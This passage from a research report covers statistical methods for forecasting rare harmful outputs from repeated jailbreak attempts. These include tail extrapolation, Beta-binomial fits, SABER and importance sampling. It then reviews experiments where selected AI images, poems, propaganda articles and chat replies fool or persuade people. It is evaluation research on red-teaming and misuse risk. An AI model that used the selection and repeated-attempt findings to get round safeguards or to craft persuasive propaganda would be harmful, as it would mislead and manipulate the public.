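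The meaning of the bound depends on how the evaluator sampled. A thousand outputs from one query bound the rate of harmful outputs for that query, while one output from each of 1,000 random queries bounds only the average rate across queries. In the second case, 0.3% of queries could still produce a harmful output every time. The estimate is also imprecise when a test finds only a few harmful outputs. If 10 outputs in 10,000 are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

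Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of an attack that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* addresses the general problem of estimating a probability too small for ordinary sampling to detect. Researchers have tried extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a test, fitting a distribution to the rates of harmful outputs across all the queries, and sampling from a model altered to produce such outputs more often.

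### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled response is harmful. Two queries may both produce a refusal when sampled once, even if this chance is one in 100 for the first and one in a billion for the second. Measuring these probabilities shows how close each query is to producing harm, and the highest ones in a small test indicate how high they might be in a larger set of queries.

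They forecast three quantities for a model that will receive n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers each query once.

Worst-query risk, behavior frequency and aggregate risk can differ widely. Suppose 9,999 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behavior, and one more has a 20% chance. The worst-query risk is 20%. The behavior frequency at a threshold of 10%, meaning the share of queries above that threshold, is one in 10,000. The aggregate risk, meaning the chance that at least one query produces the behavior when each is sampled once, is 71%. Without the one bad query, the aggregate risk would still be 63%, although no query would have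 more than a 0.01% chance.

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each rate p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so a forecast can't imply a probability above 1. They then assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

log(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

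This is how a distribution with a Gumbel-type tail behaves. They find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a set of n queries, about one should lie in the top 1/n, so the forecast for the highest score comes from setting the share to 1/n:

highest score = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign for b. Converting the score back to a probability gives the forecast worst-query risk. The paper forecasts behavior frequency as 1/n, where n is the value at which the forecast worst-query risk reaches the threshold. For aggregate risk, it simulates a large set of queries, drawing ordinary rates from the test and extreme ones from the line.

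Because the line is straight, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. In the invented example below, the evaluator has tested 1,000 queries. The fitted line passes through the values in the first two rows, and the last three rows are forecasts.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ of the highest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | one in a million |
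| 1,000 | 4.00 | one in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

An evaluator who sampled each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing harmful. But the forecast implies that a set of 100,000 queries would include one that produces a harmful output about once in 60 attempts.

The weakest step is the choice of a straight line. Jones and colleagues support it by comparing trying more queries to training for longer, since a model's error falls predictably as developers use more computing power in training. This analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove it. Other shapes are also consistent with the general theorems about extreme values, and the wrong shape can change an estimate enormously, as in the earlier example of the invented model B.

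Even if the relationship is linear, an estimate from ten points is also imprecise. The slope of the score against log n would have a standard error of at least about a third of its value. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 1.7%, but varying the slope by up to one standard error either way gives forecasts from 0.5% to 4%, even if the evaluator knows the value at 1,000 queries exactly.

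### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemical substances and nine biological ones and had a model write 100,000 queries about each. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which hadn't yet had safety training.

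Sampling every query enough times to measure tiny rates would have taken too much compute, so the researchers wrote one sentence of harmful information for each substance and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence without any sampling.

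Across all the test sizes, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure of 86% for misuse forecasts within a factor of ten, but this covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Each set of 100,000 queries is large enough for only one such test, so the 86% is based on far fewer forecasts than the 72%. Starting from a larger sample probably also raised the figure. For forecasts to 10,000 queries, the average error fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude when starting from 100 queries to 1.3 when starting from 1,000. With 1,000 queries, the error stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 as the target grew from 10,000 to 90,000,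 which is encouraging for longer extrapolations.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. This method is called the log-normal baseline because it treats −log p as log-normal, and it extrapolates from typical queries to extreme ones. It underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because they make the model look safer than it is.

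The gap was wider for behavior frequency. They forecast how often the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence would exceed thresholds between 10% and 90%, in cases where hardly any tested query had done so. The line's forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the baseline's were off by a factor of about 2,000 with 100 queries and about 11,000 with 1,000. More data made the baseline worse because its errors came mainly from assuming the wrong shape. Averaging forecasts from many test sets halved the line's error on the logarithmic scale but barely changed the baseline's, which suggests that much of the line's error was due to chance.

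Forecasts of aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries, made from only 1,000, had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. The largest targets reused queries from a pool of 100,000, so they contained no new extreme queries.

Many of these errors concern probabilities too small to matter. A model is usually unlikely to produce any given exact sentence, and the average errors in worst-query risk were all below two percentage points. A forecast of one in a billion that should have been one in 100 million is off by a factor of ten, but the error makes almost no difference to a user who tries a thousand times.

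A smaller test measured rates closer to those a user would experience. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any output that contained the key word. When they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among up to 10,000, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the highest rate in the test would remain the highest gave an error of about a factor of three. The smaller errors don't show that the method works better on sampled outputs, because sampling 500 outputs can't measure a rate below 0.2%, and rates between 0.2% and 100% leave much less room for error than the tiny probabilities of exact sentences.

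In some cases in this test, no query in the small sample had a rate above 50%, but at least one in the large set did. The forecast correctly exceeded 50% in 75% of these cases. This is only a detection rate, so a developer would also need to know how often the method raises false alarms.

The forecasts were less useful for making decisions. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing test queries on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast identified the model that would find the riskier query in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that did so more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts also tended to be slightly too high, and more so for longer extrapolations.

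We would expect such a bias if rates have a ceiling. The straight-line forecast of worst-query risk always approaches 100% as the number of queries grows, so if no wording can push a model's rate above 5%, the forecast will eventually be too high. Jones and colleagues argue that going from their tests to billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to 90,000 spans about two orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 to a billion spans six.

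### Fitting the rates of all the queries

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens when a model receives more queries. A persistent user instead tries the same queries more times, so an evaluator might want to predict success at 1,000 attempts per query from the results of 100.

A common method is to calculate the success rate for each number of attempts from 1 to 100, plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues object that ordinary regression assumes each point contributes separate information, but every point on this curve comes from the same outputs. For a single query with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one attempt determines the estimates at every other number of attempts, so the other points add no information.

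Ordinary regression also gives all the points the same weight, as if they were equally noisy. If a query produces harmful output 1% of the time and the evaluator samples it 100 times, the estimate of success at one attempt has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The estimate at 100 attempts is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether any output was harmful, and has a standard deviation of 48 points. In tests by Kazdan and colleagues, the extended regression lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

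They also criticize how Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the rates. The method, which sorted the estimated rates into bins, puts too much weight on the lowest rates and therefore predicts too little success at large numbers of attempts. Even when the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted curve was visibly weighted toward zero.

Their alternative uses the counts directly. Like the Beta-mixture law in the earlier section, it assumes that rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The probability of seeing k harmful outputs in n attempts at a random query is then

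C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

The Beta-binomial distribution gives the probability of each query's observed number of harmful outputs. The evaluator chooses the α and β that maximize the product of these probabilities over all queries. A query with no harmful outputs in 100 attempts then counts as evidence of a low rate instead of a rate of zero.

Kazdan and colleagues add a rule for choosing which query to sample next. The evaluator always picks the query with the fewest successes so far and breaks ties by picking the one with the fewest attempts. This concentrates effort on the hardest queries, which matter most for success at many attempts.

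The combination gave the closest predictions across datasets of recorded attempts at math problems, programming problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 attempts per item. These tests could not separate the contribution of the sampling rule from that of the better fit, although the rule helped a great deal in simulations where a few items were much harder than the rest. Ten thousand attempts per item were also too few to check predictions that depend on rates below about one in 10,000.

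### SABER's forecasts from 100 attempts

Feng and colleagues use the same Beta-binomial fit in SABER. They could put the fitted α and β straight into the scaling law from the earlier section, but they usually got better results by starting from the success they had measured at n attempts and using only α to extend it to N:

success at N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n attempts) × (n/N)^α

They call this the anchored estimator. It follows from the scaling law because the failure share is proportional to N^(−α), so the constant that depends on β cancels. Starting from a measured value also corrects for some of the ways real rates depart from a Beta distribution.

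For example, if 74% of queries have produced a harmful output after 100 attempts, 26% have not. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts multiplies that share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, leaving about 10%. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore about 90%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests in the 12 setups mentioned earlier. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true values, then forecast success at 1,000 attempts from random samples of 100. The anchored estimator was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The comparison method, which estimates a separate rate for each request and puts it into the simple formula for repeated attempts, was off by 12.04 points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but the results for the 12 setups average 1.66, as in the abstract.)

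Some setups were easy to forecast because nearly every request had succeeded by 1,000 attempts. In the six setups where success stayed below 95%, the average errors were 2.5 percentage points for SABER and 17 for the comparison method. SABER's largest error was a forecast of 82.5% where the true figure was 88.6%.

Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, a tendency that Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Jones and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their own forecasts. A developer who uses SABER should therefore assume that the risk is slightly higher than forecast.

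The Beta distribution passed a statistical test in nine of the 12 setups, counting one borderline case as a failure. When it failed, it was usually because too many requests almost always or almost never succeeded. The forecasts in those three setups were still fairly accurate, with errors of 0.5, 2.3 and 6.1 points. But these forecasts extrapolate only tenfold beyond the data. Larger extrapolations depend more on the requests that never succeeded in the sample, whose success rates are the least certain.

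SABER can also estimate how many attempts a user would need to reach a given success rate. This estimate is much more sensitive to errors in α than the forecast of the success rate is. With 159 requests, the standard error of α in the example above would be about 0.04 at best. Moving α by that much changes the forecast for 1,000 attempts only from 88% to 90%, but the estimated number of attempts needed to reach 95% ranges from about 4,400 to about 10,000.

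Feng and colleagues' confidence intervals for the anchored estimator account for this uncertainty in α, but not for the possibility that a Beta distribution is the wrong model.

An evaluator doesn't need many attempts per query to fit α. Feng and colleagues calculated that, with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 queries. With real data and about 8,000 attempts in total, the average error was between 2.1 and 2.3 points whether they made 50 attempts at each of 159 queries or 200 at each of 40. Evaluations that now sample each query once could therefore support a useful forecast with perhaps ten times as many attempts, provided that harmful outputs aren't too rare to appear.

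### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling reduces the cost of measuring a low rate for a particular query. The evaluator samples from an altered copy of the model in which harmful outputs are common, then corrects for the alteration. Angell and colleagues estimate the original model's rate as

rate ≈ (1/k) × sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over k sampled outputs

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge considers output x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model produces x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. A harmful output that is 5,000 times more likely under the altered model counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful output. The evaluator can calculate both probabilities exactly from the two models.

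Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one half the time. If every harmful output had the same weight of 1/5,000, then 500 samples from the altered model would contain about 250 harmful outputs, enough to estimate the original model's rate to within about 4%. Sampling the original model directly would take about five million outputs for the same precision.

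Real savings are far smaller because the weights vary. An answer contains hundreds of tokens, and small differences between the models multiply at every token, so a few outputs can have much larger weights than the rest. A more harmful altered model produces more harmful outputs, but it usually differs more from the original, which makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of their queries to search for the best compromise.

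Importance sampling matched the estimates from the 10,000 ordinary samples per query described in the previous section, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers report that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. In one comparison, 500 samples from the altered model identified more queries with a rate above zero than 1,000 ordinary samples did.

These checks don't extend to the lowest rates. Angell and colleagues left out queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful output, so they had nothing to compare with estimates far below one in 10,000. One of their estimates, for Phi-4, is five in a trillion. The figures of about one in a million and one in eight million in the previous section are also extrapolations that direct sampling hasn't confirmed.

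The formula is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful output that the original can, but an estimate from a small sample can still be far off. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the altered model produces only once in 10,000 attempts. There is a 95% chance that 500 samples will contain none of that kind, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. If one does appear, its weight is so large that the estimate will be about ten times the true rate. An evaluator could not tell from a typical sample that half of the risk was missing.

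### Forecasts for queries outside the test

Rates for individual queries can also predict what new queries will do. If a share F(t) of tested queries have rates of t or less, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ

This is the formula for the best of n outputs, applied to queries instead. If 1% of tested queries have rates above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries has a rate that high.

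Angell and colleagues tested this on the 7,725 rewordings described in the previous section. They used a random 30% to predict the worst rates among the rest, and the predictions followed the actual results closely. But each query had 25 rewordings, so nearly every query must have appeared on both sides of the split. The test shows that the method can predict how a model responds to new wordings of familiar queries. A test on unfamiliar queries would have to hold out every wording of some queries.

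They also used the measured rates as they were, without fitting a tail. This avoids choosing a shape for the tail but can't predict a rate higher than any in the test. If none of the roughly 2,300 tested wordings has a rate above 50%, the formula gives a zero chance that any new wording does. But by the rule of three, up to 0.13% of wordings could have such a rate, or about seven of the remaining 5,400.

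The line through the ten highest scores fills this gap, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates as its input. That would replace the probability of one exact sentence with the rate of all outputs that a judge considers harmful. Neither group has tested the combination.

### Where the forecasts can fail

The methods extend a test in different directions, so an evaluator can't simply pick the one with the smallest reported error.

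| Method | What it forecasts | Main assumption | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the ten highest scores | Risk from more queries | The line stays straight beyond the test | A rate for each query, however low |
| Beta-binomial fit | Success with more attempts per query | Rates follow a Beta distribution | Counts of harmful outputs |
| Importance sampling | Low rates for the tested queries | The sample covers the main kinds of harmful output | The model's weights |

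Importance sampling requires access to a model's weights, so it works only for open models and for developers testing their own. An outside evaluator with ordinary access can still count harmful outputs and fit a Beta-binomial distribution.

**A small test may contain no example of the most dangerous kind of query.** Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a group with a harmful-output rate of 20%, and all other queries have negligible rates. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of missing the group entirely. Among 100,000 queries, about ten would belong to the group, and the chance of at least one harmful output would be 86% even if the model answered each query only once. A line or Beta distribution fitted to the other queries contains no information about this group.

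**Proxies for harm can understate or overstate risk.** The probability of one exact sentence understates risk because many other sentences would convey the same information. Counting every output with a certain word can overstate it because a refusal or a useless answer may contain that word. The backtests show how well Jones and colleagues could predict these proxies, not how well they could predict useful help. SABER and importance sampling rely on judges, so they forecast how often a judge will flag an output. If people confirm only a fraction of the flags, as in the studies in the previous section, a forecast of 90% success could be accurate for flags but far too high for harm.

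Wrong flags can also disturb the sampling rule that Kazdan and colleagues propose. One wrong flag makes a safe query look easier than queries with no flags, so the evaluator stops sampling it until the others catch up. Reading flagged outputs before updating the counts would avoid this.

**The queries after release may differ from those in the test.** All the backtests drew the test queries and the target queries from the same source. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β aren't fixed properties of a model, because they describe a particular set of requests made in a particular way. In their results for GPT-4.1-mini, α ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 depending on the judge and on how they put the requests to the model. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 would reduce the share of unsuccessful requests by 29% at the lower value and by 90% at the higher one.

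Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that failures that are rare in testing can become much more likely when conditions change. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, which can reduce the problem. They also propose updating the forecast after release, when the highest rate among recent queries would show how close the model is to producing a given harm. Updating helps with gradual change, but not with a new kind of request that spreads quickly.

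**Users learn from failed attempts.** The Beta-binomial methods don't cover users who revise a query after a refusal, and Jones and colleagues also limit their misuse tests to users who don't adapt. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that success grew slowly with the number of samples when the same query was repeated, but could grow exponentially under some attacks. A forecast that is accurate for users who repeat the same query could therefore be far too low for users who adapt, and a longer test of repeated queries wouldn't reveal the difference.

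## Experiments on whether people fall for selected outputs

The forecasts in the previous section estimate how often a model will produce a harmful output. With a fake photograph or a propaganda article, the harm also depends on how people react, and measuring that requires an experiment. The most direct test is to compare how people react to selected and unselected outputs from the same model. Researchers have done roughly this with photographs, poems, news articles and political conversations.

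### Photographs picked by eye

Kamali and colleagues ran a public website where visitors judged images one at a time as real or AI-generated. The team made more than 3,000 images with three generators (Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion) and kept 450 that didn't look fake to them at first glance. Visitors also saw 149 real photographs. They were right about the AI images 76% of the time and about the real ones 74% of the time. These figures exclude images that more than 90% of visitors got right.

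The 76% therefore applies to images that somebody had already selected. To measure how much selection contributed, the team took 39 of the 450 images, generated at least 11 new ones from each image's prompt, and put all 482 new images on the website. The selected images were harder to spot than 84% of the new ones. In 35 of the 39 cases, the selected image was harder to spot than the average new image from the same prompt, and in 18 it was harder to spot than any of them.

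A user could match this with a handful of attempts. By the n/(n + 1) rule, someone who always picks the best image needs only five or six images to beat 84% of the alternatives. They would need about 11 images to beat the best of about 12 new ones in 18 cases out of 39. The team kept roughly one image in seven, so they seem to have chosen well, although they may have made many more images for some prompts than for others. People can apparently judge by eye which fake photographs will fool others.

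For the Stable Diffusion prompt described at the start of this report, visitors recognized the picked image as AI-made 37% of the time, compared with 42% to 83% for the twelve new images, with a median of 59%. Measurement error explains little of that spread, because the new images averaged more than 100 responses each, for a standard error of about four points. Visitors also called real photographs fake 26% of the time, so they would call a fake that looked just like a typical photograph fake about as often. The picked image was 11 points above that rate and the median new image was 33 points above it, so picking closed about two-thirds of the gap between the median new image and real photographs.

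The gain depended heavily on how convincing the picked image was. The table shows how far the picked image's detection rate fell below the new images' rate, which is presumably the average for the same prompt.

| Detection rate of the picked image | Gain from selection, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 30–50% | 31 |
| 50–60% | 23 |
| 60–70% | 11 |
| 70–80% | 8 |
| Over 80% | 4 |

Part of this pattern comes from grouping the images by their own results. The most convincing images were partly lucky draws, so new attempts at the same prompts look worse. If luck were the only cause, the least convincing picked images, at the other end of the table, would be easier to spot than new attempts at their prompts. They were still slightly harder to spot, which suggests that the team's choices also made a difference.

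The gain was 19.0 points for Firefly, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 7.8 for Midjourney. Midjourney's gain may be smaller because its images vary less in quality. However, each generator had only about 13 of the 39 prompts, and the subjects differed too. Three-quarters of the Stable Diffusion images in the main set were portraits, compared with 30% for the other two generators.

Different visitors also judged the two sets of images, the picked ones in the first phase of the experiment and the new ones in the second. If the second group was better at spotting fakes, all the gains are too large. The team also took the 39 images from a set it had already selected and spread them across the range of detection rates, so the average gain may not be typical of the 450.

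The design also understates the gains in other ways. Both sets of images used the team's finished prompts, so the comparison leaves out any gain from refining the prompts. That gain could be large, because prompts that produced convincing picked images also tended to produce convincing new ones. The correlation between a picked image's detection rate and the average for its prompt was 0.53.

An average can hide how much a selective user could gain by choosing the subject of an image. In the main phase, visitors recognized AI portraits only slightly less often on average than AI pictures of posed groups (72.7% versus 76.2% of the time). But 16% of the portraits were among the most convincing tenth of images, compared with 3% of the posed groups. Someone who wanted a highly convincing fake and could choose the subject would therefore do much better with a portrait.

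How long people look matters about as much as selection. The team randomly varied how long each image stayed on the screen. Visitors recognized AI images 72% of the time after one second and 82% after 20 seconds. They did worse than chance on 43% of the AI images after one second, compared with 17% after 20 seconds. People scrolling through a feed are closer to the one-second condition. Unlike these visitors, they also aren't usually looking for fakes or learning the right answer after each picture, so the experiment probably overstates how often people notice fakes in ordinary use.

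Kamali and colleagues conclude that human curation is a bottleneck to making fake images at scale. This is true for a single operation that wants thousands of convincing pictures, because somebody has to look through all the candidates. Curation is much less of an obstacle when thousands of independent users each look through a dozen of their own images.

### Poems, and what happens when the average improves

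An older experiment with poems made a cleaner comparison between selected and random outputs. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) gave GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the opening lines of poems by professional poets and had it write several continuations of each. One group of readers saw the continuations that the two researchers agreed were best, while the other saw continuations drawn at random from the same batches. Each reader saw ten pairs, each with one poem by a human and one by GPT-2, and could win €0.50 for telling them apart.

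The 89 readers who saw randomly drawn poems got 6.55 out of ten right on average, and the 96 who saw picked poems got 5.37. Guessing would give 5, so selection removed about three-quarters of the readers' advantage over guessing.

Köbis and Mossink conclude that readers could not reliably detect the picked poems. The evidence for this is thin. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.0 to 5.8 correct answers, so readers may still have had some ability to detect them. There is stronger evidence that the groups differed, by 1.2 correct answers with a margin of error of about 0.6. But these margins reflect only the variation among readers. If everyone in a group read the same ten pairs, a few unusually bad poems in the random draw could have exaggerated the effect of selection.

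Selection did less to make people like the GPT-2 poems than to make the poems pass as human. When another 384 readers chose between paired poems, they preferred the human poem 67% of the time against randomly drawn GPT-2 poems and 62% of the time against selected ones. So a selected output can pass as human and still be less appealing than the human version. An evaluator who measured only one of these outcomes would misjudge how much selection helps with the other.

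Readers later failed to identify poems from a newer model even when nobody had selected the best ones. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, had ChatGPT 3.5 write poems in the style of ten famous poets and used the first five for each poet, regardless of quality. Their 1,634 readers, most of whom seldom read poetry, judged whether a person or an AI had written each poem, seeing single poems instead of pairs. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems about one point higher than the human ones on a seven-point scale of overall quality.

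ChatGPT's ordinary poems therefore fooled readers at least as well as GPT-2's best ones had. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because imitating a poet's style is a different task from continuing a poem. Many readers also found the human poems difficult, since the poets included Chaucer and T. S. Eliot. Porter and Machery suggest that readers mistook the complexity of human poems for machine incoherence. A newer model can pass this test partly by writing poems that are easier to read.

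Better average outputs can remove the need to select, at least when the goal is to pass as human with non-experts. Selection may still improve the outputs further. Porter and Machery cite an earlier study of haiku in which readers rated unselected AI poems about the same as human ones, but rated AI poems made with human intervention above both. A test that only measures whether an output passes as human could not have detected that improvement.

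How much selection is needed also depends on the audience's standards. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) is much more critical of the poems that Porter and Machery's readers admired. Someone who wanted to fool readers like Davis might have to generate many poems and choose carefully, even if the first one would fool most people.

### Propaganda articles

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested whether articles by GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, changed what people believed. They started with six short articles published by covert campaigns that were probably linked to the Iranian or Russian state. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, then had it write three new articles.

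In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the six topics and said whether they agreed with the main point. For comparison, they also answered the questions on the other four topics without reading anything about them.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All 18 GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
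| The 16 GPT-3 articles that made the main point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three per topic, from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

In the first kind of selection, someone read the 18 articles and discarded two that never made the intended point. This raised the average by 2.1 points, so the two must have scored about 19 points below the other articles on their topics. A typical article raised agreement by about that much, so the discarded ones probably persuaded hardly anyone. Removing such failures requires only careful reading, not skill at predicting what persuades.

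Choosing the best of three had a larger effect. It raised the figure from 46.4%, for all the articles from the edited prompt, to 52.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. But Goldstein and colleagues picked each topic's best article using the same answers that they used to score it, so the winner's curse probably inflates the result.

Selecting on noisy scores may have inflated the gain only modestly. If the readers were spread evenly over the articles, each article had about 390 readers, and its score had a standard error of about 2.5 points. With three equally persuasive articles per topic, picking the highest score would then produce an apparent gain of about two points. The measured gain was 6.3 points, about three times that, so the articles must have differed in persuasiveness. The earlier correction for noisy scores, multiplying by r², reduces the gain to about 5.6 points. The data are public,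 so anyone could check this by choosing the winners with half of the respondents and scoring them with the other half.

A more serious limitation is that a propagandist would need survey results to choose this way. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that propagandists could choose the articles themselves or pay a crowd to do it. But Broockman and colleagues found that the professionals and laypeople they tested were poor at judging what persuades people, so choosing by intuition would probably achieve only part of the 5.6-point gain. A campaign that can afford to test its articles could achieve most of the gain.

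The comparison with the original propaganda is also uneven, because the 52.7% is for the best of three AI articles on each topic, while the 47.4% is for the only human article. A human propagandist who wrote three articles and used the one that tested best would presumably do better than 47.4%.

Not every campaign would want to select its best outputs. Goldstein and colleagues point out that AI lets propagandists show people many articles that give the same message in different words. A campaign that publishes everything it generates gets the average effect of its articles, so the average-case figure of 43.5% is the right one for it. However, that figure describes the effect of reading only one article.

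### A scoring model that picks each reply

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) automated the selection of outputs and then measured its effect on new people. British adults discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them, then rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

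In randomly chosen conversations, the model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn, or 20 in the last experiment. A version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations scored the candidates, and the participant received the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Conversations averaged seven turns, so a participant in the last experiment would typically have read seven of 140 candidate replies.

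Participants' opinions weren't used to choose the replies they saw, so the winner's curse doesn't affect these results. For two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, selection raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, it changed the effect by −0.08 points with 12 replies and +0.80 with 20, for a weighted average of +0.63. The −0.08 result has a margin of error of about one point, so it doesn't conflict with the positive one.

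Hackenburg and colleagues also report the effects without selection in the version of their paper that *Science* accepted. The table shows their results alongside those of Goldstein and colleagues. The two studies measured persuasion differently, so only the last column is even roughly comparable.

| Selection | Effect without it | Effect with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding two of 18 GPT-3 articles | 19.1 | 21.2 | 11% |
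| Best of three GPT-3 articles per topic (inflated) | 22.0 | 28.3 | 29% |
| Best of 12 replies per turn, open models | 7.3 | 9.6 | 32% |
| Best of 12 or 20 replies per turn, commercial models | 9.8 | 10.4 | 6% |

Selection raised the smaller open model's effect from about six points to about nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An evaluator who tested the small model's ordinary replies would have rated it well below GPT-4o. But anyone with a good scoring model could close that gap, and the small model runs on a laptop, where a commercial developer's safeguards don't apply.

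### Why the commercial models gained so little

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial developers' training makes a model's replies more consistent, which leaves the scoring model less to choose from. The earlier formula for the gain, r × σ × the expected maximum, helps test this idea, where r is how well the scoring model judges replies and σ is how much their true effects vary. The expected maximum is 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20. Dividing the measured gains by these numbers gives r × σ of about 1.4 points for the open models and 0.4 for the commercial ones in the last experiment. The formula covers a single choice rather than seven in a row, so only the ratio between these values is meaningful, and it is more than three.

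Either σ or r could be responsible for the gains. σ explains the result if commercial models' replies differ only a third as much in persuasiveness, and r explains it if the replies differ just as much but the scoring model can't identify the better ones. Hackenburg and colleagues point to how widely the scores varied for each model's replies. A narrow spread would fit their explanation, but a scoring model that couldn't separate good replies from bad would also give them all similar scores.

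There is some reason to favor low variation as the explanation. The scoring model was a version of GPT-4o trained on many conversations with GPT-4o, so it should have scored that model's replies at least as accurately as Llama's. A stronger test would show participants high-scoring and low-scoring replies from the same commercial model and measure how much their effects differ.

A different instruction made the same models much more persuasive, so people's resistance to persuasion does not explain the small gain from choosing among replies. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. In the last experiment, telling GPT-4.5 to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 15.5 points, compared with 10.5 for the other strategies, according to their supplement. That five-point difference is about six times what the commercial models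 gained from choosing among 20 replies.

The scoring model could choose only among replies to the same instruction, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge limited the variety of replies. They expect that choosing among replies to different instructions would work better, and they describe their result as a likely lower bound. They also searched for the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training, using cross-fitting to avoid the winner's curse. They estimate its effect at 15.9 points, 69% above the average across all the combinations tested. Some of that gap exists only because the average includes weak models that no serious campaign would use. Still, choosing the best combination evidently increases persuasion far more than choosing among the replies from one combination.

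Even if a given model and instruction produce nearly identical replies each time, independent users will try different models and instructions. Those who find a good combination can share it, and everyone who copies it benefits without selecting anything. An evaluator who tests one instruction and finds that replies hardly vary would miss how much users can gain by searching and sharing.

### What else selection changes

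Selecting replies for one quality can change others. When the scoring model selected replies for the Llama models, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for false claims. The selected replies also contained about 1.2 more claims per conversation. Across the study, conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, so the scoring model may have been selecting replies largely for how much information they contained.

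The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in the research. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that accuracy may fall because a model runs out of reliable facts as it includes more information, and then uses weaker material. Whatever the cause, testing the factual accuracy of a model's ordinary replies would slightly overstate the accuracy of the replies a persuasion campaign would send.

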